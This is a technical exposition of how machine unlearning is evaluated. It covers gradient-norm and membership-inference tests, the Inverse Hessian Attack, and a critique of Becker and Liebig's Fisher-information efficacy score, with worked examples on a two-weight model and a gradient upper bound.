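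A small penalty on large weights makes the gradients non-zero but barely more informative. If training minimises the summed loss plus $0.005\|w\|^2$, the gradient norm on (0,1) is 0.010 when the point is alone and 0.005 when it has a copy. Removing the point lowers the prediction by 0.990 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, so retention differs 200-fold while the gradient differs only twofold. In this example, the missing information is in the leverage, which is 0.990 for the lone point and 0.498 for the point with a copy. For such a fit, the error after removal equals the present error divided by one minus the leverage.

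As the penalty shrinks to zero, the lone point's error and one minus its leverage both go to zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) derives a replacement for the smallest-norm fit. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, the error on point $i$ after its removal is

$$\frac{[(XX^{\top})^{-1}y]_i}{[(XX^{\top})^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

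This gives 1 for the lone point and 0.2 for (0.8, 0.6), as in the table. So, at least in a linear model, retention can be computed without retraining even when every gradient is zero, but the calculation requires the rest of the training data.

### What to compare the norm with

In each row of the table, the norm after retraining equals the drop in prediction, because every input has length 1. This norm is 0 for the duplicated point and 1 for the lone point, so a point's gradient norm needs to be compared with its norm under a retrained model. An unlearning method can also make the norm too large. If it overshot to $w=(1,-1)$, the lone point would have a norm of 2, which would distinguish the model from a retrained one.

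Retrained models give the reference directly, but retraining takes a lot of computation. A reference that takes less is the gradient norm on comparable examples that the model never saw. Wang and colleagues in effect used this when they trained a small neural network to recognise members from the gradient norms in every layer, using 10,000 known training passages and 10,000 known unseen ones. On the Pythia model with a billion parameters, the network found 22 per cent of members while wrongly flagging 0.5 per cent of non-members. GradNorm found 0.25 per cent of members at the same false-positive rate. So gradient norms carry information about membership, but a single threshold for all texts misses most of it.

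The unseen examples must be comparable, though. In another test, the classifier had to pick the true ending of a training passage from a list that also held 20 endings generated by the model. It succeeded 22 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for a classifier trained on such generated endings. Ordinary unseen text was the wrong reference because a model fits its own text well without having trained on it.

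Reference models also have to be trained like the target model. On one image collection, Golbari and colleagues found that Carlini and colleagues' attack detected 7.59 per cent of members, at a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, when its reference models were trained under the same conditions as the target. That fell to 2.27 per cent when the training settings, the source of the images and the share of members all differed. Researchers also need a reference when they use GradNorm to check unlearning, as Chen, He and colleagues (2026) do in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* for models that handle both images and text.

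Some tests instead change the model's weights and measure how it responds. Nasr and colleagues studied federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. An attacker changes the shared weights to raise the loss on a chosen record. If another party holds that record, that party's next round of training quickly reduces the gradient again. For one network, this raised the attack's accuracy from 79.2 to 82.1 per cent when the attacker ran the central server. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) makes a similar change to a finished language model and measures how far its internal features move. This approach would fail in the two-weight example, because the gradient is zero and a step along it would leave the weights unchanged.

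Golbari and colleagues use the gradient of the margin, which is the gap between the model's score for the right class and its highest score for any other. Unlike the gradient of the loss, it does not vanish when the loss does. In theory, when certain networks are trained until the loss is almost zero, their final weights point in the direction of a weighted sum of the training examples' margin gradients. The attack tries to recover the coefficients in this sum and treats a large one as evidence that the example was in the training set. On CIFAR-10 it found 2.76 per cent of members, compared with 0.11 per cent for gradient norms at the same error rate. It works best when the list of candidates contains most of the training set. In the two-weight model, the gradient of each prediction is the input itself, so the final weights $(1,1)$ are one times $(1,0)$ plus one times $(0,1)$. If the data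 contains an exact copy of an example, any split of the coefficient between the two copies gives the same sum, so the final weights alone do not determine how much to credit to each.

### The Inverse Hessian Attack

Many membership tests use only a model's outputs, and a 2019 proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues suggested that access to the model's parameters would not improve these tests. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the proof does not apply to stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small random batches.

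The proof assumes that training produces weights $\theta$ with probability proportional to $e^{-L/T}$, where $L$ is the total training loss at $\theta$ and $T$ measures the randomness of training. Adding a point $z$ to the data then multiplies this probability by $e^{-\ell(z,\theta)/T}$, up to a constant factor. Under this assumption, the weights would provide no evidence about whether $z$ was in the training data beyond the loss on $z$. The assumption fits an algorithm that adds specially designed noise and shrinks its steps towards zero, but in ordinary training the steps stay finite and the noise comes from the choice of batches.

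That noise is strongest in directions where the loss curves steeply, but so is the pull back towards the minimum. According to the results that Suri and colleagues build on, the two effects roughly cancel when the learning rate and weight decay are small. The weights then scatter about equally in all directions around the minimum, and how likely training is to end at $\theta$ depends on how far $\theta$ is from that minimum. Two sets of weights with the same loss can lie at different distances, so the loss alone does not determine how likely training is to end at each.

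The test for $z$ therefore compares two distances: from $\theta$ to the minimum for data with $z$, and from $\theta$ to the minimum for data without it. Newton steps estimate both. Let $v_z=H^{-1}g_z$ be the step for the point and $v_0=H^{-1}\nabla L_0$ the step for the other data, where $L_0$ is their summed loss divided by $n$. The first squared distance minus the second is about

$$\frac1n\left(\frac1n\|v_z\|^2+2\,v_0^{\top}v_z\right).$$

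A negative value is evidence of membership. If the model trained on $z$ and has converged, the pull of the other data balances the pull of $z$, so $v_0\approx-v_z/n$ and the expression equals $-\|v_z\|^2/n^2$. If the model never trained on $z$, the other data balance among themselves, so $v_0\approx0$ and the expression equals $+\|v_z\|^2/n^2$. The length of $v_z$ is the same in both cases, so the second term, which compares the point's pull with that of the rest of the data, separates members from non-members.

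The full score of the Inverse Hessian Attack also includes the loss on $z$ and two small corrections for weight decay. Suri and colleagues tested it on small networks and a linear classifier, with 128 models for each dataset. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each method ranked a random member above a random non-member.

| Method | Shopping records | Odd or even digits | Clothing images |
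|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss | 53.1 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| Self-influence, exact Hessian | 53.1 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| Carlini and colleagues' attack | 64.4 | 56.8 | 57.8 |
| Inverse Hessian Attack | 70.3 | 54.2 | 59.4 |

On the shopping records, the new attack identified 13.69 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false alarm rate without training any reference models, compared with 4.70 per cent for Carlini and colleagues' attack. Self-influence did no better than loss, even with an exact Hessian. On a smaller version of the same data, the new attack scored 59.1 using only the term in $\|v_z\|^2$, 70.4 using only the comparison with the other data, and 77.9 using both.

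The Inverse Hessian Attack has the drawback of needing all the other training records. When it used a random 90 per cent of them, its detection rate at 0.1 per cent false alarms fell from 19.09 to 4.17 per cent. The extra data, rather than the weights, might therefore explain its success. To check, Suri and colleagues ran an attack that has the same data but uses only outputs, comparing those of the target with those of models retrained without the record. It scored 73.7, against 79.1 for the Inverse Hessian Attack, so access to the weights does seem to help.

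Successful attacks also disagree about which points are exposed. At a false alarm rate of about 30 per cent, the Inverse Hessian Attack and Carlini and colleagues' attack each found roughly 65 per cent of 500 members. They gave the same answer for only 43.6 per cent of the 500, whereas two unrelated tests with those success rates would agree on about 54 per cent. A ranking of points by one attack's score may therefore be a poor predictor of their ranking by the other's.

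The main practical limit is scale, because the exact version stores and inverts the full Hessian. Conjugate gradients avoid this and gave almost the same accuracy on small networks, but took 85 seconds per record, or about 79 days for all 80,000 shopping records in the training set. The result also depends on the damping constant. For a deeper network, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the detection rate from 1.14 to 13.11 per cent at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Suri and colleagues know of no way to choose the constant in advance.

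The theory has gaps in the cases that matter most for unlearning. It assumes that removing one point leaves the Hessian and the minimum loss unchanged, which is least plausible for outliers, the points that models tend to memorise. It also assumes that the minimum loss is not zero, which excludes the two-weight example. Finally, it describes weights that have settled around a minimum through ordinary training. An unlearning method may move them to values where ordinary training would never have ended, and there the two distances no longer have the same meaning.

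## How does the Fisher information become an uncertainty score for forgetting?

The Inverse Hessian Attack needs a Hessian and all the other training records. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, proposed a much simpler check that needs only the unlearned model and the forget set. They wanted to avoid both retraining and adversarial attacks, since an attack can fail just because it is badly tuned. Their efficacy score is one divided by the average squared gradient norm on the forget set, which they justify with the Fisher information.

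### What the Fisher information measures

The Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown parameter. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $q$. Each toss carries Fisher information $1/(q(1-q))$ about $q$, which is 4 for a fair coin, so 100 tosses carry 400. The inverse of the total information is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate of $q$ can have. The standard error is at least $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$ after 100 tosses and at least 0.005 after 10,000.

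A classifier has many parameters, so its Fisher information is a matrix. Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to label $y$ for input $x$, and let $g_{(x,y)}$ be the gradient of the loss when $y$ is the label. For $n$ inputs, the average Fisher information is

$$F(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\!\left[g_{(x_i,y)}\,g_{(x_i,y)}^{\top}\right],$$

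where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Like the Hessian, $F$ has a row and a column for every parameter. It equals the Hessian that the average loss would have if the labels really did follow the model's predictions.

Each diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix is the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to one parameter. Their sum, the trace, is the average squared gradient norm. Computing the trace takes only first derivatives and doesn't require storing the full matrix.

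### Labels from the model or from the data

Many researchers replace the labels drawn from the model with the labels in the dataset. The result is called the empirical Fisher, and the original is called the true Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the two can differ greatly. Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sample estimate of the true Fisher, because its labels come from the data distribution rather than the model's.

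If a two-class classifier gives the correct label probability $p$, the derivative of its loss with respect to its raw score has size $1-p$ for the correct label and $p$ for the other label. The true Fisher averages the squared derivative over labels drawn from the model, which gives $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$. The empirical Fisher uses the actual label, which gives $(1-p)^2$. At $p=0.98$, the true Fisher is 0.0196 and the empirical Fisher is 0.0004. At $p=0.02$, where the model is confidently wrong, the true Fisher is again 0.0196 but the empirical Fisher is 0.9604, so only the empirical Fisher depends on whether the model is right.

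The true and empirical Fisher differ more starkly in least-squares regression. The true Fisher depends only on the inputs, so it stays the same however well the model fits. The empirical Fisher multiplies each input's contribution by the model's squared error on that input, so it falls to zero when the fit is perfect.

Kunstner and colleagues show that the versions agree near a minimum if the model can represent the process that generated the labels and there is enough data, relative to the model's flexibility, to find the right parameters. High accuracy does not guarantee either condition. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation for a correctly specified model with 73 per cent accuracy, but a bad one for misspecified models with at least 85 per cent. Large neural networks usually fail the data condition because they can fit nearly every training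 example. The gradient for each example then approaches zero at a minimum, and so does the empirical Fisher, while the Hessian generally does not.

Drawing one label per input from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the name "empirical Fisher" may be a "fateful historical misnomer" for the average outer product of each gradient with itself. Some statisticians also use "empirical Fisher" for a different matrix, which uses the observed inputs but draws the labels from the model.

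### From the Fisher trace to the efficacy score

Becker and Liebig define the true Fisher through second derivatives, then switch to an approximation, which they call Levenberg–Marquardt, that uses the actual labels. They cite Martens (2014), *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, for this step, but Martens warns that the empirical Fisher, the version with actual labels, differs from the usual Fisher in important ways and is considerably less useful as a measure of curvature. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, also use an approximation called Levenberg–Marquardt, but they draw the labels from the model.

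The trace of the empirical Fisher on a forget set $D_f$ is

$$T(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{z\in D_f}\|g_z\|^2,$$

and the efficacy score is $1/T(\theta)$, or infinity if $T(\theta)=0$. If a forget set has two points with gradient norms of 1 and 3, the trace is $(1+9)/2=5$ and the score is 0.2. Becker and Liebig read a lower score as better forgetting, with zero as the ideal. They accept that even a retrained model will rarely get near zero, because it can generalise from the remaining data, and that the best achievable score is hard to know. They therefore recommend the score for comparing unlearning methods with each other. They also derive an upper bound on it that takes less computation.

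Squaring before averaging gives the largest gradients most of the weight. Suppose that 99 of 100 forgotten points have a gradient norm of 0 and the last has a norm of 10. The trace is 1, the same as if all 100 had a norm of 1, so the score would not show that the model still fits 99 of the points perfectly.

### Information or uncertainty?

Becker and Liebig interpret the trace both as the amount of information the parameters carry about the data and as the parameters' epistemic uncertainty with respect to the data, meaning uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. They argue that successful unlearning should reduce the information and increase the uncertainty, but the trace cannot both fall and rise. Their score follows the uncertainty interpretation, since a low score requires a high trace. Under the information interpretation, the same low score would mean that the model now holds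 more information about the points it was supposed to forget.

The uncertainty interpretation also conflicts with ordinary statistics, where more Fisher information means a smaller standard error, as in the coin example. Becker and Liebig cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, for the link between the trace and uncertainty. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that a learner can be fairly sure of the parameters when the likelihood is sharply peaked, and less sure when it is flat, because many values then fit about equally well. They mention the trace of the inverse Fisher information matrix as one summary of uncertainty.

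With one parameter, the efficacy score is the inverse of the Fisher information, so a low score would normally mean low uncertainty. With several parameters, the score is the inverse of the trace, while standard uncertainty is the trace of the inverse, and the two can be very different. If the Fisher information matrix is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, the score is about 0.01 and the standard uncertainty is about 100, because the score depends mostly on the parameter that the data determine well and the uncertainty depends mostly on the other one.

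Becker and Liebig also interpret the trace as a measure of how far the parameters could vary while still describing the data equally well. This is backwards too if the trace measures curvature, because higher curvature means the parameters can vary less before the fit worsens. But the empirical trace does not reliably measure curvature for a network that has fitted its data.

The efficacy score still has a simpler justification. A high trace means that small changes to the weights would strongly affect the loss on the forget set, which usually happens when the model fits those points badly. The score is then similar to GradNorm and has the same weakness with points that the model would have fitted even without training on them.

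### The score on a model with two weights

The two-weight model from the previous section, with (0,1) as the point to forget, shows what happens when a lower value always counts as better. The comparison uses the original weights, the retrained weights and a third set that too much unlearning might produce.

| Model | Weights | Prediction (label is 1) | Gradient norm | Efficacy score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
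| Original | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Retrained | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Damaged | (1, −5) | −5 | 6 | 0.028 |

The damaged model gets the best score, although its prediction is five units away from the retrained model's. Checking performance on the retain set would not detect the damage, because the damaged model still fits the point (1,0) exactly. Such odd predictions can also reveal which points were forgotten. Golatkar and colleagues observed this in image classifiers they had fine-tuned on random labels, whose predictions on the forgotten images clustered near chance, unlike a retrained model's.

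No fixed target would repair the score, because the retrained model scores 1, 25 and infinity in the previous section's three cases. In the last case, where an exact copy of the point stays in the data, a perfect unlearning method gets the worst possible score. Using the true Fisher information would not help either. For this regression with unit noise, its trace on (0,1) is 1 for all three models in the table, so the score would be 1 before and after any change to the weights.

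The score can also change without any change in the model's behaviour. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same. But the squared gradient with respect to the enlarged weights becomes a hundred times smaller, and the squared gradient with respect to the reduced weights becomes a hundred times larger. Scores are therefore most comparable between models whose weights have similar scales.

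### The experiment on small image classifiers

Becker and Liebig tested two hypotheses: that applying an unlearning method always lowers the efficacy score on the forget set, and that a lower score always means a less successful adversarial attack. They used the first 100 images of each class from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs, which they converted to greyscale). For each dataset, they trained 20 small fully connected ReLU networks from different random starting weights. They then removed 1, 10, 25, 50, 80 or all 100 images of a single class.

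Each network went through three unlearning methods, 240 runs per method. One was retraining, with the same starting weights and settings as the original.

Amnesiac Unlearning, which Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) introduced in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, requires a record of how each batch changed the weights during training. To forget a set of points, it subtracts every change that came from a batch with at least one of them:

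$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\sum_{\text{batches } b \text{ that meet } D_f}\Delta_b.$$

This also removes what the model learned from the other images in those batches. It does not reproduce training without those batches, because each later update depended on the weights left by the earlier ones.

Fisher Forgetting, from Golatkar and colleagues, adds random noise to the weights to hide the difference between the trained model and a retrained one. The noise on each weight is proportional to $F^{-1/4}$, where $F$ is that weight's Fisher information on the retain set. A weight with Fisher information of 0.0001 therefore gets ten times as much noise as one with a value of 1. Low Fisher information has its standard interpretation here, which is that the weight can vary without much harm.

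The table gives average accuracy on MNIST, in per cent. Before unlearning, the networks correctly classified every training image and 87 per cent of the test images.

| Images to forget | Retrained, forget set | Fisher Forgetting, forget set | Amnesiac, forget set | Amnesiac, retain set |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 19 |
| 25 | 96 | 100 | 0 | 16 |
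| 50 | 89 | 100 | 0 | 11 |
| 80 | 57 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 13 |

Retraining and Fisher Forgetting kept 100 per cent accuracy on the retain set, while Amnesiac Unlearning brought it close to the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. This is probably because forgetting the whole class undoes nearly all of the training. An epoch on 1,000 images in batches of 32 has about 32 updates. If the order is random, one image affects about 3 per cent of them, 10 images about 28 per cent and 100 images about 97 per cent. Graves and colleagues designed the method for small deletions and say that larger ones need some fine-tuning afterwards. Becker and Liebig describe no such step, so their results are little evidence of how well the method works when used as intended.

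Fisher Forgetting, by contrast, left accuracy unchanged on the forget, retain and test sets at every size of forget set, and lowered the efficacy score only slightly. Becker and Liebig attribute this to clipping the Fisher values, which they took from an extended version of the original paper. Golatkar and colleagues had seen much larger effects with a convolutional network. When they removed 100 images from CIFAR-10, the error on those images rose from 0 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent after retraining, but the error on the retain set also rose to 8 per cent.

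Becker and Liebig report the same patterns on CIFAR-10, but those networks were already poor, classifying only about 55 per cent of the retain set and 26 per cent of the test set correctly. The runs therefore provide little evidence about networks that have fitted their training data.

### Efficacy scores before and after unlearning

Training raised the efficacy scores, as expected when gradients shrink. Retraining without the forget set lowered them, and the drop was larger when more images were left out. Leaving out a single image hardly changed the score.

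Single images also gave by far the widest range of scores, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{13}$, which corresponds to gradient norms from about 3,000 down to $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Membership inference on the original models varied little over the same images, so most of the range in scores did not reflect how exposed an image was. The score is least stable for deletion requests that concern only one or a few records, and many requests may be of this kind.

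The fall in scores after retraining can be explained by how well the remaining data predicts the forgotten images, so it doesn't show that the method measures retention. Each model was retrained without the images in its forget set, so its retention of them is zero by definition, whether the set holds one image or 100. Only the number of remaining examples of the class changes. A network trained on 99 other images of the digit 3 can easily classify the missing one, so its gradient stays small, but a network trained on none of them misclassifies all 100, and the gradients are large.

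Amnesiac Unlearning's scores, by contrast, fell below those of the original models when it removed several images, but rose as it removed more. Becker and Liebig explain that undoing more updates moves the network towards its starting weights, and its score towards that of an untrained network. An untrained network retains nothing, yet its score indicates less forgetting than that of a network damaged by undoing only some of its updates. This is probably because the untrained network spreads its predictions over all the classes, whereas the damaged one can be confidently wrong and have much larger gradients.

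As their adversarial attack, Becker and Liebig used a membership inference attack that uses only a model's outputs, and averaged the membership probabilities it assigned to the forgotten images. All three methods lowered this average, and removing more images lowered it further. Lower efficacy scores went with lower membership probabilities for retraining and Fisher Forgetting, but with higher probabilities for Amnesiac Unlearning.

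They rejected the hypothesis about attacks because of this reversal. They rejected the other hypothesis because Amnesiac Unlearning raised the score for single images, and because its scores rose as the forget set grew. Amnesiac Unlearning produces the same weights whether it deletes points one at a time or all at once, so a series of deletion requests could keep raising the score while the model loses more of what it learned.

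### Does the direction of the change save the score?

Becker and Liebig reply that the methods move the weights in different directions. Retraining produces the desired weights directly, and Fisher Forgetting is meant to obscure the difference between the model's weights and those. Amnesiac Unlearning moves the weights back towards their values at the start of training. They conclude that the score is useful for methods that move the weights towards those of a retrained model, and that other methods may need other scores.

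This restriction is sensible but difficult to apply. Measuring whether the weights are moving towards a retrained model requires having that model, and the score was meant to make retraining unnecessary. The evidence for the restricted claim is also thin. It comes mainly from retraining itself, because Fisher Forgetting hardly changed the networks in this experiment.

Moving in the right direction is not enough in the two-weight example either. The step from $(1,1)$ to the damaged weights $(1,-5)$ points towards the retrained weights $(1,0)$ but goes six times as far as it should, and the score improves throughout the step.

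Becker and Liebig use an example to argue against relying on accuracy or attacks. If someone resets a network's final classifying layers and leaves its feature-extraction layers untouched, performance collapses, although the network still contains information from the forgotten data. The same example counts against the efficacy score, since resetting the classifier can produce large gradients on the forget set without removing anything from the earlier layers.

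### Error multiplied by uncertainty

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses uncertainty differently. It treats a model as a probability distribution over parameters, as in Bayesian statistics. Each training example multiplies that distribution by a factor, so removing the example means dividing by its factor. Many training algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent, can be written as approximate versions of this process. The equation estimates the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up one contribution from each. Influence functions are a special case of the equation.

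For least-squares regression the result is exact. Let $e_i$ be the model's prediction on point $i$ minus its label, and $H_{-i}$ the Hessian of the summed loss without that point. Removing the point changes the prediction on it by

$$f_i(\theta_{-i})-f_i(\theta)=v_{-i}\,e_i,\qquad v_{-i}=x_i^{\top}H_{-i}^{-1}x_i.$$

The factor $v_{-i}$ is the variance of the prediction, up to the noise level, when the model is fitted without the point. Like uncertainty in ordinary statistics, it is calculated from the inverse of the curvature. In the earlier regression with three points, the third point has an error of −1.071 and a variance of $9/5=1.8$. Their product, −1.929, is exactly the fall in the prediction from 4.929 to 3.

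In the two-weight model with a small penalty, the variance is 100 for the lone point, because only the penalty constrains the second weight after that point is removed. If a copy remains, the variance is 0.99. The gradient does not capture this hundredfold difference, which accounts for most of the difference in retention.

For a model with one output, the squared gradient norm in the efficacy score is $e_i^2\|\nabla f_i\|^2$, where $e_i$ is the error and $\nabla f_i$ is the gradient of the output. It has no term for what the other data determine. Applying the memory-perturbation equation to plain stochastic gradient descent makes the variance $\|\nabla f_i\|^2$, which gives scores much like a gradient norm. Nickl and colleagues suggest improving such scores by restoring an estimate of the variance.

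A large error means different things in the two approaches. In the memory-perturbation equation, a large error in the original model predicts that removing the point will have a large effect. In the efficacy score, a large error in the unlearned model counts as evidence that removal worked. These claims are compatible because they concern different models, but interpreting a gradient therefore requires knowing whether it comes from before or after unlearning.

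For deep networks, Nickl and colleagues use the full Hessian in place of $H_{-i}$ to avoid calculating a new Hessian for every point. This brings back the problem with leverage. For the lone point in the two-weight example, the variance drops from 100 to 0.99 and the predicted change is −0.0098, about a hundredth of the true change.

The approximation still worked well enough to rank examples. On three image collections, each with a different network, the estimates correlated well with the actual changes in prediction after removing an example. Most examples had very little effect, while the most influential ones included ambiguous and possibly mislabelled images. On photographs of clothing, the estimates also predicted which classes would matter most if removed entirely. Shirts and pullovers had the largest effect on test loss, and bags and trousers had the smallest.

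How well the method predicted test loss depended heavily on the quality of the variance estimate. During ordinary training, keeping only the diagonal of the curvature matrix gave poor predictions. K-FAC did better, but both got worse when the network overfitted. A training algorithm that maintains an estimate of uncertainty gave the best match. Nickl and colleagues were mainly trying to predict how well a model generalises, so these results don't test whether an unlearning method has removed a point.

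### Later use, and uncertainty about predictions

The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists the efficacy score among evaluation metrics under the name "epistemic uncertainty", but the later benchmarks examined here do not use it. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) groups Becker and Liebig's work with theoretical approaches that make strong assumptions or need inefficient access to a model's internals.

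Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, compared 23 unlearning methods with 11 metrics. They measured accuracy, several forms of membership inference, the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, and the computing resources used, but not the efficacy score. Their version of Amnesiac Unlearning includes a few epochs of training on the retain set to restore performance. The metrics in *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning on images, also compare unlearned models with retrained ones, for example by the distance between their weights or outputs. Such comparisons would immediately reveal the damage to the two-weight model, but they require the retraining that Becker and Liebig hoped to avoid.

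Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, object that Becker and Liebig's score concerns the parameters and does not directly address how confident the model is in its answers. They instead measure uncertainty about predictions, using conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's single answer into a set of plausible labels. On held-out images, they set a probability threshold that the correct label exceeds in 95 per cent of cases. For a new image, the set contains every label whose probability is above that threshold.

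Fake forgetting occurs when a model misclassifies a forgotten image but the correct label is still in its conformal prediction set. After fine-tuning on the training data with a random 10 per cent of the images removed, a CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 192 of the removed images. The set still contained the correct label for 112 of these, or 58.3 per cent. The conformal ratio divides the share of images whose set contains the correct label by the average set size, so a model scores high if its sets are small and usually contain the correct label.

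Retrained models also keep the correct label in their sets for many of the images they misclassify, 30.6 per cent in the same test and 57.3 per cent when the forget set was half the data. Finding the correct label in the set is therefore weak evidence of retention. Shi and colleagues allow for this by using two standards. The ratio should be close to that of a retrained model when the goal is privacy, and as low as possible when the goal is to remove biases or wrong information. This distinction resembles the one between untraining and unlearning, but the efficacy score applies the "as low as possible" standard to both.

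*LoTUS* (2025), an unlearning method that also works with the uncertainty of predictions, is meant to remove only what the model learned from the forget set itself and keep what it could have learned from other data. After successful unlearning, a forgotten image should be as hard to identify from the model's outputs as an image the model never saw.

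## How can the scores be computed without a gradient for every example?

Computing the efficacy score requires the length of a separate gradient for every point in the forget set. Training software normally runs a batch of examples through the network together and returns only one gradient for their combined loss, which is enough for a training step. Storing the gradient for one example takes as much memory as storing the model's weights. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, estimate that the gradients of ten examples take about 1.5 gigabytes for the word-embedding layer alone.

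To avoid this, Becker and Liebig suggest averaging the gradients and then measuring the length of the average. This gives an upper bound on the efficacy score.

### Deriving the bound

Let the forget set have $N$ points, let $g_{z,i}$ be the derivative of the loss on point $z$ with respect to parameter $i$, and let $\bar g$ be the average of the $N$ gradients. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds for any two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$ of the same length:

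$$\Big(\sum_z a_z b_z\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_z a_z^2\Big)\Big(\sum_z b_z^2\Big).$$

Take $a_z=g_{z,i}$ and set every $b_z$ to 1. The last bracket is then $N$, so

$$\Big(\sum_z g_{z,i}\Big)^2\le N\sum_z g_{z,i}^2.$$

Dividing by $N^2$ turns the left side into the square of the average derivative:

$$\bar g_i^{\,2}\le\frac1N\sum_z g_{z,i}^2.$$

Adding this up over all the parameters gives the squared length of the average gradient on the left and the empirical Fisher trace $T$ on the right. Taking inverses reverses the inequality:

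$$\|\bar g\|^2\le T\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\frac1T\le\frac{1}{\|\bar g\|^2}.$$

The gap between the two sides is the variance of the per-example gradients, meaning their average squared distance from $\bar g$. Expanding the square shows why:

$$\frac1N\sum_z\|g_z-\bar g\|^2=T-2\,\bar g^{\top}\bar g+\|\bar g\|^2=T-\|\bar g\|^2.$$

The bound is therefore tight when the gradients are nearly equal. Suppose a model has one parameter and its gradients on two forgotten points are 3 and 3.2. The square of their average is 9.61 and the average of their squares is 9.62, so the score and the bound are both about 0.104. If the gradients are 3 and −3, the square of their average is 0 and the average of their squares is 9, so the score is about 0.11 but the bound is infinite.

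This can happen with real data, for example when two nearly identical photographs have opposite labels and a two-class model gives each label a probability of 0.5. The gradients for the two photographs are nearly equal and opposite, so their average is close to zero even though the model fits neither label.

For a single point, the average gradient is the point's own gradient, so the bound equals the score and saves no computation. This limits the bound's usefulness, because deletion requests often concern a single record.

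### What a one-sided bound permits

Becker and Liebig read a low score as better forgetting, so a low bound is informative: if it is 0.1, the score is at most 0.1. If the bound is high, the score could be anywhere below it. In terms of gradients, a long average gradient proves that the individual gradients are long on average, but a short one may come either from short gradients or from long ones that cancel. (Guarantees of removal also use the length of an average gradient, but over the retain set, where a small value is the desirable one.)

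Comparing two models' bounds doesn't show which model has the lower score. For example, a model with gradients of 3 and −3 scores 0.11, while a model with gradients of 1 and 1 scores 1. Their bounds are infinity and 1, so the model with the lower score has the higher bound. Proving that one model scores lower would require its bound to be below the other model's actual score, and finding that score requires the calculation that the bound is supposed to replace.

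In Becker and Liebig's experiments, the bounds were about an order of magnitude above the scores, but the distributions for different forget-set sizes stayed in the same order and had similar shapes. Becker and Liebig conclude that the bound is suitable for comparing unlearning results. That is reasonable for their networks, but their forget sets always came from a single class, whose images probably push the weights in similar directions. In a mixed forget set, more of these effects on the weights could cancel out.

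Measurements of the gradient noise scale suggest how large the gap could be elsewhere. This quantity, which engineers use to choose batch sizes, is the variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of their average. If the noise scale is $\nu$ and the forget set is a random sample of $N$ points, the bound exceeds the score by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1+\nu}{1+\nu/N}.$$

Aach, Wang and colleagues measured the noise scale in more than 400 training runs (*OpenGNS*, 2026). It was in the hundreds of images for image generators, up to tens of thousands for classifiers, and up to about a million tokens for language models. With a noise scale of 300 and 100 forgotten images, the factor is about 75. For the factor to be 10 with 100 images, the noise scale would have to be only 10.

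The same theory gives an estimate of the trace itself from group averages. Suppose 100 forgotten points are split at random into four groups of 25. The squared length of the average gradient is 5 on average across the four groups, and 2 for all 100 points together. If $V$ is the variance of single gradients, it contributes $V/25$ to the 5 and $V/100$ to the 2. The difference of 3 is therefore $0.03V$, so $V=100$. Subtracting $V/100$ from 2 leaves 1 for the squared length of the underlying average gradient, and the estimated trace is $100+1=101$. The estimated score is about 0.0099, compared with a bound of 0.5.

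This estimate of the trace needs only the group gradients and is correct on average over random groupings, but it can be noisy. In simulations, Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024, *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*) found that smaller groups always gave a more precise noise scale for the same number of examples. The smallest group is a single example, which again requires the per-example norms.

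### How much computation does the bound save?

Becker and Liebig give the computational complexity of the score as $O(|D|F+|D|G|\theta|)$, where $|D|$ is the number of points, $F$ the compute needed to run the model on one point, $G$ the compute needed for the gradient computation, and $|\theta|$ the number of parameters. For the bound, they give $O(|D|F+G|\theta|)$, since it takes the gradient once instead of $|D|$ times. With 1,000 points, the gradient part would need a thousandth as much compute.

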